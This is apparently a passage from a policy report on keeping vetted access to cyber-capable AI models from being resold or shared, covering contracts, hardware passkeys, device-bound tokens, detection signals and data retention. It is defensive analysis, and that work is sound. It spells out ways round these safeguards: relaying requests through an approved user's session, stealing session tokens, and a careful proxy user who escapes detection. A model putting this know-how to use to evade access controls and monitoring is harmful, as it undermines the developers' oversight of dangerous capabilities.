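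A client who receives only a finished report gets no credential and can't query the model, so the report does not seem to count as "access to the capabilities" under clause 4. But OpenAI's onboarding guide limits Daybreak to internal work and excludes security services that a company offers to others. The overview permits tests on systems the user doesn't own, with explicit authorisation. The two rules are compatible if a company may test, say, a supplier's system for its own protection but may not sell such tests.

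A company that wants to sell them has to join the partner programme. OpenAI says the partner's trained staff use the AI themselves and the customer receives only the results. It says the partner also agrees the limits of each job with the customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. This review distinguishes the arrangement from proxy use.

Anthropic's rules leave less room for argument about who may have access, because they rely on things Anthropic can check, such as the named teams and user limits of its higher tiers. OpenAI's "valid need" standard better describes who ought to have access, but OpenAI can't easily see whether a customer has applied it. It is unclear whether Anthropic also asks its approved users to accept unlimited liability.

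### Why a shell company has less to fear

A contract deters people who have something to lose. Suppose an outsider offers two companies $50,000 each for their access. One is an established firm with $20 million in assets, and the other is a shell company with $10,000. In each case, OpenAI has a 10% chance of catching the seller and winning $5 million in damages.

The firm's expected loss is $500,000, ten times what the outsider is offering. The shell can lose only the $10,000 it has, so its expected loss is $1,000. These figures are invented, but the difference doesn't depend much on them. Lawyers call a company like the shell judgment-proof, because however much a court awards against it, the winner will collect almost nothing.

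The firm would probably lose customers as well, and its testers would lose a tool they use every day. The shell's owners can close it and register another. A court might hold them personally responsible if they lied in the application, but OpenAI would have to find them first, which is harder if the shell has a nominee owner.

Even an established firm may take the risk if it doesn't expect to get caught. The legitimate company that reportedly bought Cobalt Strike for the Conti gang received about $30,000. A firm that could lose $5 million if caught would still come out ahead on average by accepting that payment if the chance of discovery were below 0.6%. Unlimited liability is therefore a weak deterrent unless OpenAI also has a realistic chance of noticing the sale.

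The addendum is still useful against a shell company, because it lets OpenAI close the account at once without going to court. It has less effect on an employee who leaks access against the firm's wishes. He hasn't signed anything with OpenAI, and his employer bears the cost. The employer can discipline or sue him but may not recover much.

### How a passkey login works

A password is a piece of text, so an approved user can send it to anyone. A passkey login replaces it with a secret that the user never sees. On a physical security key, it works like this:

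1. When the user registers, the security key creates two matching numbers for OpenAI's website. It gives the public one to the server and keeps the private one in a chip.
2. At each login, the server sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the security key, along with the address of the website the user is actually visiting.
4. The user touches the key, and may also have to enter a PIN. The key then uses its private number to sign the challenge and the address.
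5. The server checks the signature with the public number, and confirms that the challenge and the address are the right ones.
6. The server issues a session token, and later requests carry this token instead of a new signature.

A fake login page fails at the third step because the browser reports the fake site's address, for which the security key has no private number. Even if the fake page passes on a real challenge from OpenAI, it can't get a signature that OpenAI's server would accept. The user doesn't need to spot the fake. This is the main advantage over codes sent by text message, which people can type into the wrong page. Hackers who broke into the server would find only public numbers, which they could not use to log in.

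Passkeys on phones and in password managers follow the same steps, but software can often copy the private number to the user's other devices. This helps users who lose a phone, but another person could also end up with a copy.

For this reason OpenAI does not count those passkeys towards its hardware requirement. The physical key must hold a current certificate under FIDO2, the industry standard for such devices, and the private number must not leave the key. During registration the key sends signed information about its model, so OpenAI can check the model without relying on what the user says. The TrustKey T110 and T120 are currently ineligible, and OpenAI gives no reason.

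### OpenAI's deadlines in 2026

OpenAI tightened its rules for individual members in stages:

- **1 June.** Individuals who used the most capable and permissive cyber models had to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, still accepted software passkeys.
- **1 September.** All individual Daybreak accounts had to start using hardware security keys, as OpenAI announced on 10 August.
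- **1 October.** Existing individual members had to meet the requirements by this date to keep their access, according to the Daybreak overview.

OpenAI does not explain why there are two autumn dates. It may have applied the rule to new applicants in September and given existing members another month, or it may have moved the deadline. The FIDO Alliance reported in advance that members who did not comply would fall back to the default models.

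Members now need two secure sign-in methods. At least one must be a qualifying hardware key, and one must work across devices. The setting turns off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. It also shortens sessions and sends an email alert when someone logs in. Members who turn it off can lose their approval. To reapply, they must repeat the identity check, and OpenAI may not approve them.

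A member who loses every sign-in method can use a saved recovery key. A thief could copy that key, so OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* imposes a 48-hour wait after anyone enters one. Support staff cannot shorten the process or reset the login. That protects members from an impostor who talks a support agent into handing over an account, but a member who also loses the recovery keys may never get back in.

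A member may keep a software passkey alongside the hardware key, and OpenAI does not say in its instructions whether logging in with the software passkey still gives access to the reduced safeguards. If it does, members must own a hardware key but do not need to have it with them when they log in. However, the set-up steps ask members to choose which hardware key they will use for Daybreak, which suggests that there is a separate check.

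Organisations follow different rules because Advanced Account Security is not available for company-managed accounts. In April, OpenAI let them confirm instead that their single sign-on, the system staff use to log in to all their work software, resists phishing. The current onboarding guide tells organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red, but it doesn't say that the single sign-on must resist phishing.

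The most detailed login rules therefore cover individuals, who can apply only for the weaker tier, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as writing exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%. The test focuses on work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it understates what Blue adds for everyday defence, but a leaked Red login would still be far more useful to an attacker than a leaked Blue one.

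A reasonable explanation for the difference is that a large company has a security team to manage its logins and would face unlimited damages if it managed them badly, whereas an individual may have neither a security team nor the money to pay damages. But a Red account's protection against phishing then depends on the customer's own login system, and the customer may overestimate how secure that system is.

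A hardware key also can't correct a vetting mistake, because if OpenAI has approved the wrong person, the key will still let that person in. OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to verify again. It hasn't said what the fault was or how many accounts were affected.

### What a hardware key stops

The table shows what a hardware key achieves on its own and what a developer could add by tying the credentials issued after login to one device.

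| What someone tries | With a hardware key at login | With device-bound credentials as well |
|---|---|---|
| Using a copied password | Fails, because password login is off | No change |
| Tricking the user with a fake login page | Fails | No change |
| Selling a login to someone far away | The seller has no password to send | The seller can't send a session token either |
| Using a copied session token | Works until the session ends | Fails, unless the thief also gets or controls the device's key |
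| Using a copied API key | Works, because the program never logs in | Fails if the developer has replaced the API key |
| Asking an approved user to run the requests | Works | Works |

Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the rule disrupts criminals who resell compromised accounts. Yubico has a commercial interest in this claim because it makes security keys and sells them to OpenAI's users at a special price, but it is probably right about hacked accounts. The sellers that Okta studied could message a stranger a username and password, which no longer works if the account has no password.

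The rule does less to stop approved users from selling their own access. A seller could mail the security key to a buyer, but this is slow and leaves the seller without it. More likely, the seller would log in and run other people's requests through the open session. A relay can serve many customers through one session, so the seller might have to touch the key only occasionally. Shorter sessions would make this less convenient, but OpenAI has not said how short its sessions are.

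Thieves can also bypass the login by stealing session tokens with infostealers or fake portals like UNC6993's. The theft happens after the login, so it works however secure the login was.

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes a separate dilemma with API keys. Requiring a touch of the security key for every request would prevent a program from running overnight, but without that requirement, anyone who steals the program's credential can use it. OpenAI has chosen not to require a touch for each request from organisations. Its list of approved network addresses reduces the risk for GPT-6 Cyber, but the onboarding guide does not mention such a list for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model that completed 95% of the advanced requests.

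Session theft can happen on any service that issues a copyable token after login, although Forrester, a technology research and advisory company, describes it as unique to OpenAI's case. Forrester also suggests replacing hardware keys with software passkeys that stay on one device, backed up by a password manager that synchronises them. But a synchronised passkey is no longer confined to one device, so a seller might be able to share it remotely.

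Its concerns about fairness are stronger. Security keys may be hard to buy in some countries, and people with limited dexterity or poor eyesight may struggle to use them. These people could lose vetted access without doing anything to make OpenAI suspicious. Any alternative would need another way to keep the private number on one device.

### Tying a token to one device

Two standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force describe how to make a token useless to anyone who lacks a matching private key. Both apply to OAuth, a widely used system for giving software access to an account.

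Under RFC 9449, published in 2023, the user's software creates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The server ties the token to that key. The software then attaches a signed note to each request. The note contains the request type, the destination address, the time, a unique number and a digital fingerprint of the token. The server checks the signature against the key tied to the token.

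A thief who copies only the token can't sign a new note. If he also copies an old note, it won't work for a different address, and the server can reject it as out of date or already used. The software signs each request without the approved user noticing or having to touch anything. A program running overnight can sign its requests the same way, which resolves much of Forrester's dilemma.

Under RFC 8705, published in 2020, the server performs the check when the software opens its encrypted connection. The software presents a certificate, a file containing its public key, and proves that it has the matching private key. The server ties the token to that certificate and refuses the token on any connection that uses a different one. This suits companies that already issue certificates to their own servers, but is more awkward for ordinary web browsers. It is also more awkward for services where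 an intermediate server handles the encryption, because that server has to pass the certificate details along.

Either standard could also protect programs that now use API keys, but the developer would have to replace the keys with OAuth tokens. Anthropic's short-lived credentials are a step toward this. However, a thief who acts within minutes, as Unit 42 has seen attackers do, could still use a one-hour credential for most of the hour. If the server also tied the credential to a private key, a thief who copied only the credential could not use it.

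The protection depends on where the software keeps the private key, and neither standard requires a secure chip. If the key is in an ordinary file next to the token, an infostealer can take both, so a developer that wants to prevent this should require a chip or other storage that prevents the key from being copied. Even then, malicious software on the user's machine could use the chip to sign requests for as long as the software remains there. But the thief would have to keep control of the machine rather than just steal a token and sell it, which gives the victim more chance to notice. Browser sessions usually rely on cookies rather than OAuth tokens, so they would need a separate but similar scheme.

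OpenAI's help pages on account security describe shorter sessions, login alerts and a list of active sessions, but not tokens of this kind. Adding them would require changing both the software customers use and OpenAI's servers. This seems most worthwhile for Daybreak Red, which has fewer customers to convert and where a stolen credential could do more harm.

Device-bound tokens would still identify a machine, not a person. An internal tool that serves a whole company would sign every employee's requests with the same key. An approved user who wanted to sell access could relay outsiders' requests through her registered laptop, and each request would reach OpenAI with a valid token and signature.

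## Detecting that someone else is using an account

A developer can't see who is using an account. It must use the requests, the credential sent with each one and some details of the connection to infer whether the user is still the person it approved. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor for misuse, but neither appears to have published how often it catches sharing or how often it wrongly suspects honest users. Existing accuracy figures come from other kinds of account, such as those for games and films, so they apply to vetted access only by analogy.

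### Signs within one account

Two sessions open at the same time may mean two people, or one person with a laptop and a phone. cside, which sells software for detecting account sharing, notes that a company can't distinguish these cases by counting sessions alone and needs evidence about the devices. Counting is even less useful for AI accounts, because one approved user can start a dozen software agents and leave them running unattended.

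Implausible travel means two logins too far apart for one person to have made both. If someone logs in from London and an hour later from Singapore, a single user would have had to travel nearly 11,000 kilometres in that hour. The usual innocent explanation is a VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from wherever the VPN's server is. Palo Alto Networks' *Demystifying Impossible Traveler Detection* describes how a company's VPN can cause false alarms when it switches to another gateway. The databases that match network addresses to places also contain errors, and Ping Identity's *Impossible Travel 101* warns against relying on this signal alone. That warning probably matters more for security testers than for most people, since many testers use VPNs every day.

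Identifying the device helps explain why an account appears in two distant places. Fingerprint's *How to detect impossible travel and stop suspicious logins* treats one device in both places as a likely VPN, and two devices as a stronger sign of sharing or theft. Fingerprint sells device identification, but the reasoning is sound. A new device alone is weak evidence, because people replace their laptops and borrow spares.

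A developer can combine these details by comparing each login with the account's history. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) applies this method to hijacked company accounts. It uses a record of each user's typical locations and browsers, attributes later logins that don't fit to the attacker, and reports few false alarms. But the method needs a period when only the legitimate user had the account. If a colleague has borrowed a login every week from the beginning, his laptop is part of the history. A front organisation's account might show no change, because the real user has used it from the start.

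Round-the-clock use suggests that people in several time zones are using the account, as with the relay pools, but it could also come from a program running overnight or a firm with offices in London and Sydney. Requests typed into a chat window at every hour for a month are harder to explain than requests from software.

An abrupt change of language or subject can reveal a new person even when the login looks normal. Suppose a malware analyst writes in English for six months, then spends an evening asking in Portuguese about a bank's login page. She may have a new client, or someone else may be using her account. Because access to the model is vetted, the developer has an application describing her work, and a reviewer can check whether the new subject fits it.

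Comparing an account's activity with its past behaviour works badly for accounts that several people use legitimately. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) tested a system called COMPA on 78 popular Twitter accounts, comparing the latest 100 messages from each with its earlier behaviour. Most accounts were very consistent, but a handful varied a lot, and COMPA could not characterise accounts with several authors. An API key used by a 12-person security team has the same problem, because the team has no single style that would make an outsider's use stand out.

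### Signs across many accounts

If 40 accounts use the same payment card, one person may control them all, or an employer may be paying for its staff. Shared payment details are therefore most suspicious when the account holders claim to be unconnected.

Network addresses can link accounts in a similar way. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a method that joins accounts if they use the same address within a short time, then records the size of each resulting group. The paper assumes that ordinary customers rarely share an address this way, though it acknowledges that they sometimes do. An office's whole staff may reach the internet through one address, so their accounts could be joined by mistake. The method is better suited to detecting mass registration. At the AI video company that Okta studied, probable bots made over 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 addresses,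 or more than 400 per address.

Similar requests can connect accounts that share no card or address. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts were a sign of distillation. Google caught a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning while it was under way, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

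Honest users also send similar requests. A commercial product may attach the same instructions to every customer's question, and when somebody publishes a serious software flaw, hundreds of approved security teams may ask about it that afternoon. Their questions would become less frequent once they had fixed the flaw, whereas a distillation campaign continues for as long as its operators need data.

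All these comparisons help against pools and mass registration, but they wouldn't help against a seller who has a single vetted account and pays for it with their own card, because the developer would have nothing to compare.

### Test purchases

An investigator can also buy resold access and send a harmless request that contains a long string of random letters and digits. The developer then searches its stored prompts for the string to find the account and credential the request came through.

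The string is random so that nobody else could have sent it by chance. A match is much stronger evidence than an odd login, because it directly connects the account to the seller.

One marked request may be enough to identify the account if the seller has only one. If a relay instead picks at random from 100 accounts, 100 marked requests would reveal about 63 of them (1 − 0.99^100), and 500 would reveal about 99. The developer could then close nearly the whole pool at once, before the operator had time to replace accounts one by one.

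A match doesn't show that the account's owner is guilty, since the seller may have stolen the key. The developer should first check whether the request came from the owner's usual network and ask the owner about it. If nothing matches, the relay may have altered the request or sent it to a different company's model. The purchase also pays the seller and may break the developer's terms, so an outside investigator should get the developer's agreement first.

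No developer appears to have published the result of such a test. Okta's test of Ecomagent came closest, but the identifiers Okta looked for can only suggest which cloud company handled a request, not whose account was used.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials. Those firms would be well placed to find sellers worth testing.

### What the published accuracy figures measure

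*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) looked for changes of player in online battle games, where people sometimes pay an expert to raise their ranking. The method compares an account's play across successive groups of matches. A change in preferred position was one of the main signs. In a test on ten accounts that the researchers controlled, the method caught eight.

With only ten accounts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The method also flagged 15 other accounts as suspicious, but the researchers could not confirm who had played on them, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They recommend the method for rapid triage, which seems right.

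*Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) tried to identify shared film accounts from their ratings alone. Its method could select a group containing roughly 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts in that group had only one user.

That 40% depends on how common sharing was in the data. If half the accounts were shared, the method wrongly flagged about 47% of the single-user accounts. If the same method were used where only one account in a hundred was shared, less than 2% of the accounts it flagged would actually be shared.

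### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer has 10,000 vetted accounts, of which 100 are shared. A signal that catches 90% of the shared accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones would flag 90 shared accounts and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 31% of its flags would be right (90 out of 288). Most of the flags would be wrong, despite the 2% error rate, because honest accounts outnumber shared ones by 99 to 1.

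The developer could add a second signal that catches 80% of shared accounts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the two signals are independent and the developer acts only on accounts flagged by both, 72 of the 90 shared accounts and about 10 of the 198 honest ones remain. About 88% of the flags are now right, but the developer misses 28 shared accounts.

The same result follows from the odds. Before any flag, the odds that an account is shared are 1 to 99. The first signal is 45 times as likely to flag a shared account as an honest one (90% divided by 2%), so its flag raises the odds to 45 to 99. The second is 16 times as likely (80% divided by 5%), so its flag raises them to 720 to 99, a probability of 88%.

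Multiplying like this is valid only if an honest account that sets off the first signal is no more likely than any other honest account to set off the second. A travelling team breaks that assumption. If the signals are implausible travel and a new device, a group of testers who fly to a client, connect through a VPN and work on the client's spare laptops will set off both on the same trip.

Suppose such teams account for 100 of the 198 false alarms, and the second signal flags 80 of those 100 and about 5 of the other 98. The developer then has 85 false alarms instead of 10, and only 46% of its flags are right. The second signal can still have an overall error rate of 5%, because the only change is in which honest accounts it flags.

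| When the developer acts | Shared accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first signal | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| On both, if independent | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| On both, with travelling teams | 72 | 85 | 46% |
| On either, if independent | 98 | 683 | 13% |

In the worst case, all 198 honest accounts would set off both signals. Only 27% of the flags would then be right, which is worse than using the first signal alone.

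A developer should combine signals that have different innocent causes. Implausible travel and a change of subject are a better pair than implausible travel and a new device, although work for a new client could explain both the travel and the new subject.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real proportion of vetted accounts that are shared. If it were 10 in 10,000 instead of 100, only about 42% of the accounts flagged by two independent signals would actually be shared.

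### When a cloud provider runs the service

A developer can use these signals only if it has the records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes customers' data on its own platform, in Microsoft's Foundry and in some services sold through Amazon and Google. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of the Google service that Google manages, the cloud provider processes the data. Anthropic could therefore handle the records of one customer who buys Claude through Amazon but not those of another.

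Anthropic requires prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days on every platform, but its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that data retained on Bedrock stays with Amazon. Tracing a test purchase routed through Bedrock might therefore require Amazon's help. OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Bedrock, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

It isn't clear how much Anthropic can learn from the data Amazon holds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, required customers to turn on a setting called provider data sharing before they could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This suggests that Anthropic would receive the data, but the setting may only let Anthropic's automated checks run on data that stays with Amazon, or the arrangement may have changed since June. InfoQ (2026) advised customers who had turned the setting on for a whole account to restore their earlier privacy settings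 after the export order withdrew both models.

Splitting the records also makes it harder to compare accounts. If an operator has some accounts with Anthropic and others with Amazon, each company has records of only part of the operator's activity. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from the text of a prompt, so that they can find matches without revealing what customers wrote. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so it would find exact copies but not the variations that Anthropic describes. To catch those variations, companies would need a hash that gives similar codes for similar texts, which may reveal more about the prompts.

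### When nobody keeps the prompts

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers. The developer can still check each request as it arrives, and may keep login and billing records. But it can't search past prompts and answers for a change of subject or an investigator's random string, or compare them across accounts.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026 for this reason. The company says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that customers in regulated industries objected to the rule and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models.

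Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers temporary zero retention only for the Fable models, which are on general sale, so the headline goes too far for Mythos. For vetted Mythos users, the main alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began to roll out in autumn 2026. OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and requires that system for GPT-6 Cyber if a customer's project uses zero retention.

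| System | Where the prompts are | Who gets the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day storage | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on some routes | Anthropic's reviewers can examine flagged content |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, if it chooses | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or with OpenAI but locked with the customer's keys | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its type and severity |

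Warning the customer works well against theft, because an honest firm can easily check whether its own staff sent the requests. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and a small hospital may have nobody on duty at night.

Sending longer-term warnings to the customer works badly when the customer is the one misusing the access. A front organisation would receive the warning about its own activity and could ignore it. Anthropic can still act on whatever its real-time classifiers catch, but its announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving copies of the longer-term warnings. OpenAI's design is better here because OpenAI at least learns that something serious has happened and can decide whether to act. But its staff can't read the prompts, so they may have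 to judge a suspected front on only a category and a severity score.

Even the standard 30 days is short for investigating sharing. If an approved user has answered a friend's questions for a year, the developer can normally examine only the last month, unless it flagged something earlier.

### The careful proxy user

A proxy user who wants to avoid notice hardly has to do anything unusual, since every login signal correctly shows that she is the one using the account. If she rewords the outsider's question, the writing style is still hers, and a random string that an investigator had put in the question would never reach the developer.

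The subject of a request might reveal that an account holder is asking for someone else, but only if it falls outside her work. A tester who examines banking software all week can add a question about another bank without attracting attention. Suppose five of the 205 requests she sends in a week are for a friend, and a reviewer reads a random 1% of all requests. The reviewer has about a 5% chance of reading at least one of the five, and even then the request would probably look routine.

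The best evidence is therefore likely to come from outside the account. The friend might talk, as a member of the Mythos group did, or investigators might find an exploit after an attack and match it to an answer that the developer still has on record. An employer can also compare requests with its list of authorised jobs, which the developer doesn't have. If the tester can't say which client a question was for, that is a better reason for suspicion than anything in her login history.

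### Privacy and the cost of a wrong suspension

Approved users' stored prompts include questions about unfixed flaws and would be very useful to an attacker, so keeping them creates a risk. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers see the data, logs every conversation they open in a record they can't alter, and normally deletes the data after 30 days. The monitoring seems reasonable in exchange for access to models this capable, especially since users know about it when they apply.

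Secret monitoring is harder to defend. From April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code checked whether users who connected through a proxy had a Chinese time zone, or a proxy address linked to China or a Chinese AI laboratory. It encoded the result as tiny changes to the date format and an apostrophe in the text it sent with each request, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. A Reddit user found the code, and Anthropic removed it after protests. An employee said it was an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and that stronger protections had since replaced it.

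Anthropic had a legitimate reason to look for resellers, but a user's time zone is weak evidence of resale. It would also match an American engineer using her company's proxy on a business trip to Shanghai. The code ran in a tool that can read users' files and run commands, so customers had good reason to worry about what else it might report. Anthropic could have disclosed that it collects connection details to detect resale without explaining exactly how.

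How much a false alarm harms an honest user depends on what the developer does next. If the developer suspended all 288 accounts that the first signal flagged in the example, 198 honest users would lose access, perhaps while their own systems were under attack. Asking users to log in again instead would take each honest user about a minute.

Suppose a wrongful suspension does $20,000 of damage on average, and leaving a shared account open does $30,000. Suspending an account is then worthwhile only if it is more than 40% likely to be shared (20,000 / (20,000 + 30,000)). The first signal alone puts the probability at 31%, which is too low to justify suspension. Two independent signals raise it to 88%, which is high enough, but with travelling teams the figure falls to 46% and the decision is close. The threshold should be lower for Daybreak Red than for Blue, since leaving a shared Red account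 open would do more damage.

Developers already have milder options than removing a user. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists tighter blocking, lower usage limits, a required new login and a move to a lower tier, with removal as the last resort. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high risk, which lets them continue ordinary work while somebody investigates.

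The response should also suit the kind of sharing that the developer suspects:

- **A copied session token.** Ending every session and requiring a login with the hardware key would shut out the thief and barely trouble the owner.
- **A sold or borrowed login.** A renewed identity check with a live selfie could show that the approved user is no longer the one at the keyboard. It would not expose a seller who is willing to sit for the selfie.
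- **Too many people on a company's key.** The developer could ask an administrator to explain who used it and to move everyone else to an ordinary project.
- **A marked request from a test purchase.** The developer could block the credential at once, because the evidence is strong, and wait to find out whether the owner sold it before closing the account.

A suspended user also needs a way to appeal. OpenAI says that customers who use Private Safety Processing can investigate a decision in their own records and choose which prompts to show OpenAI. A travelling team could clear itself of suspicion with a client's letter and plane tickets, if someone at the developer reads them quickly.
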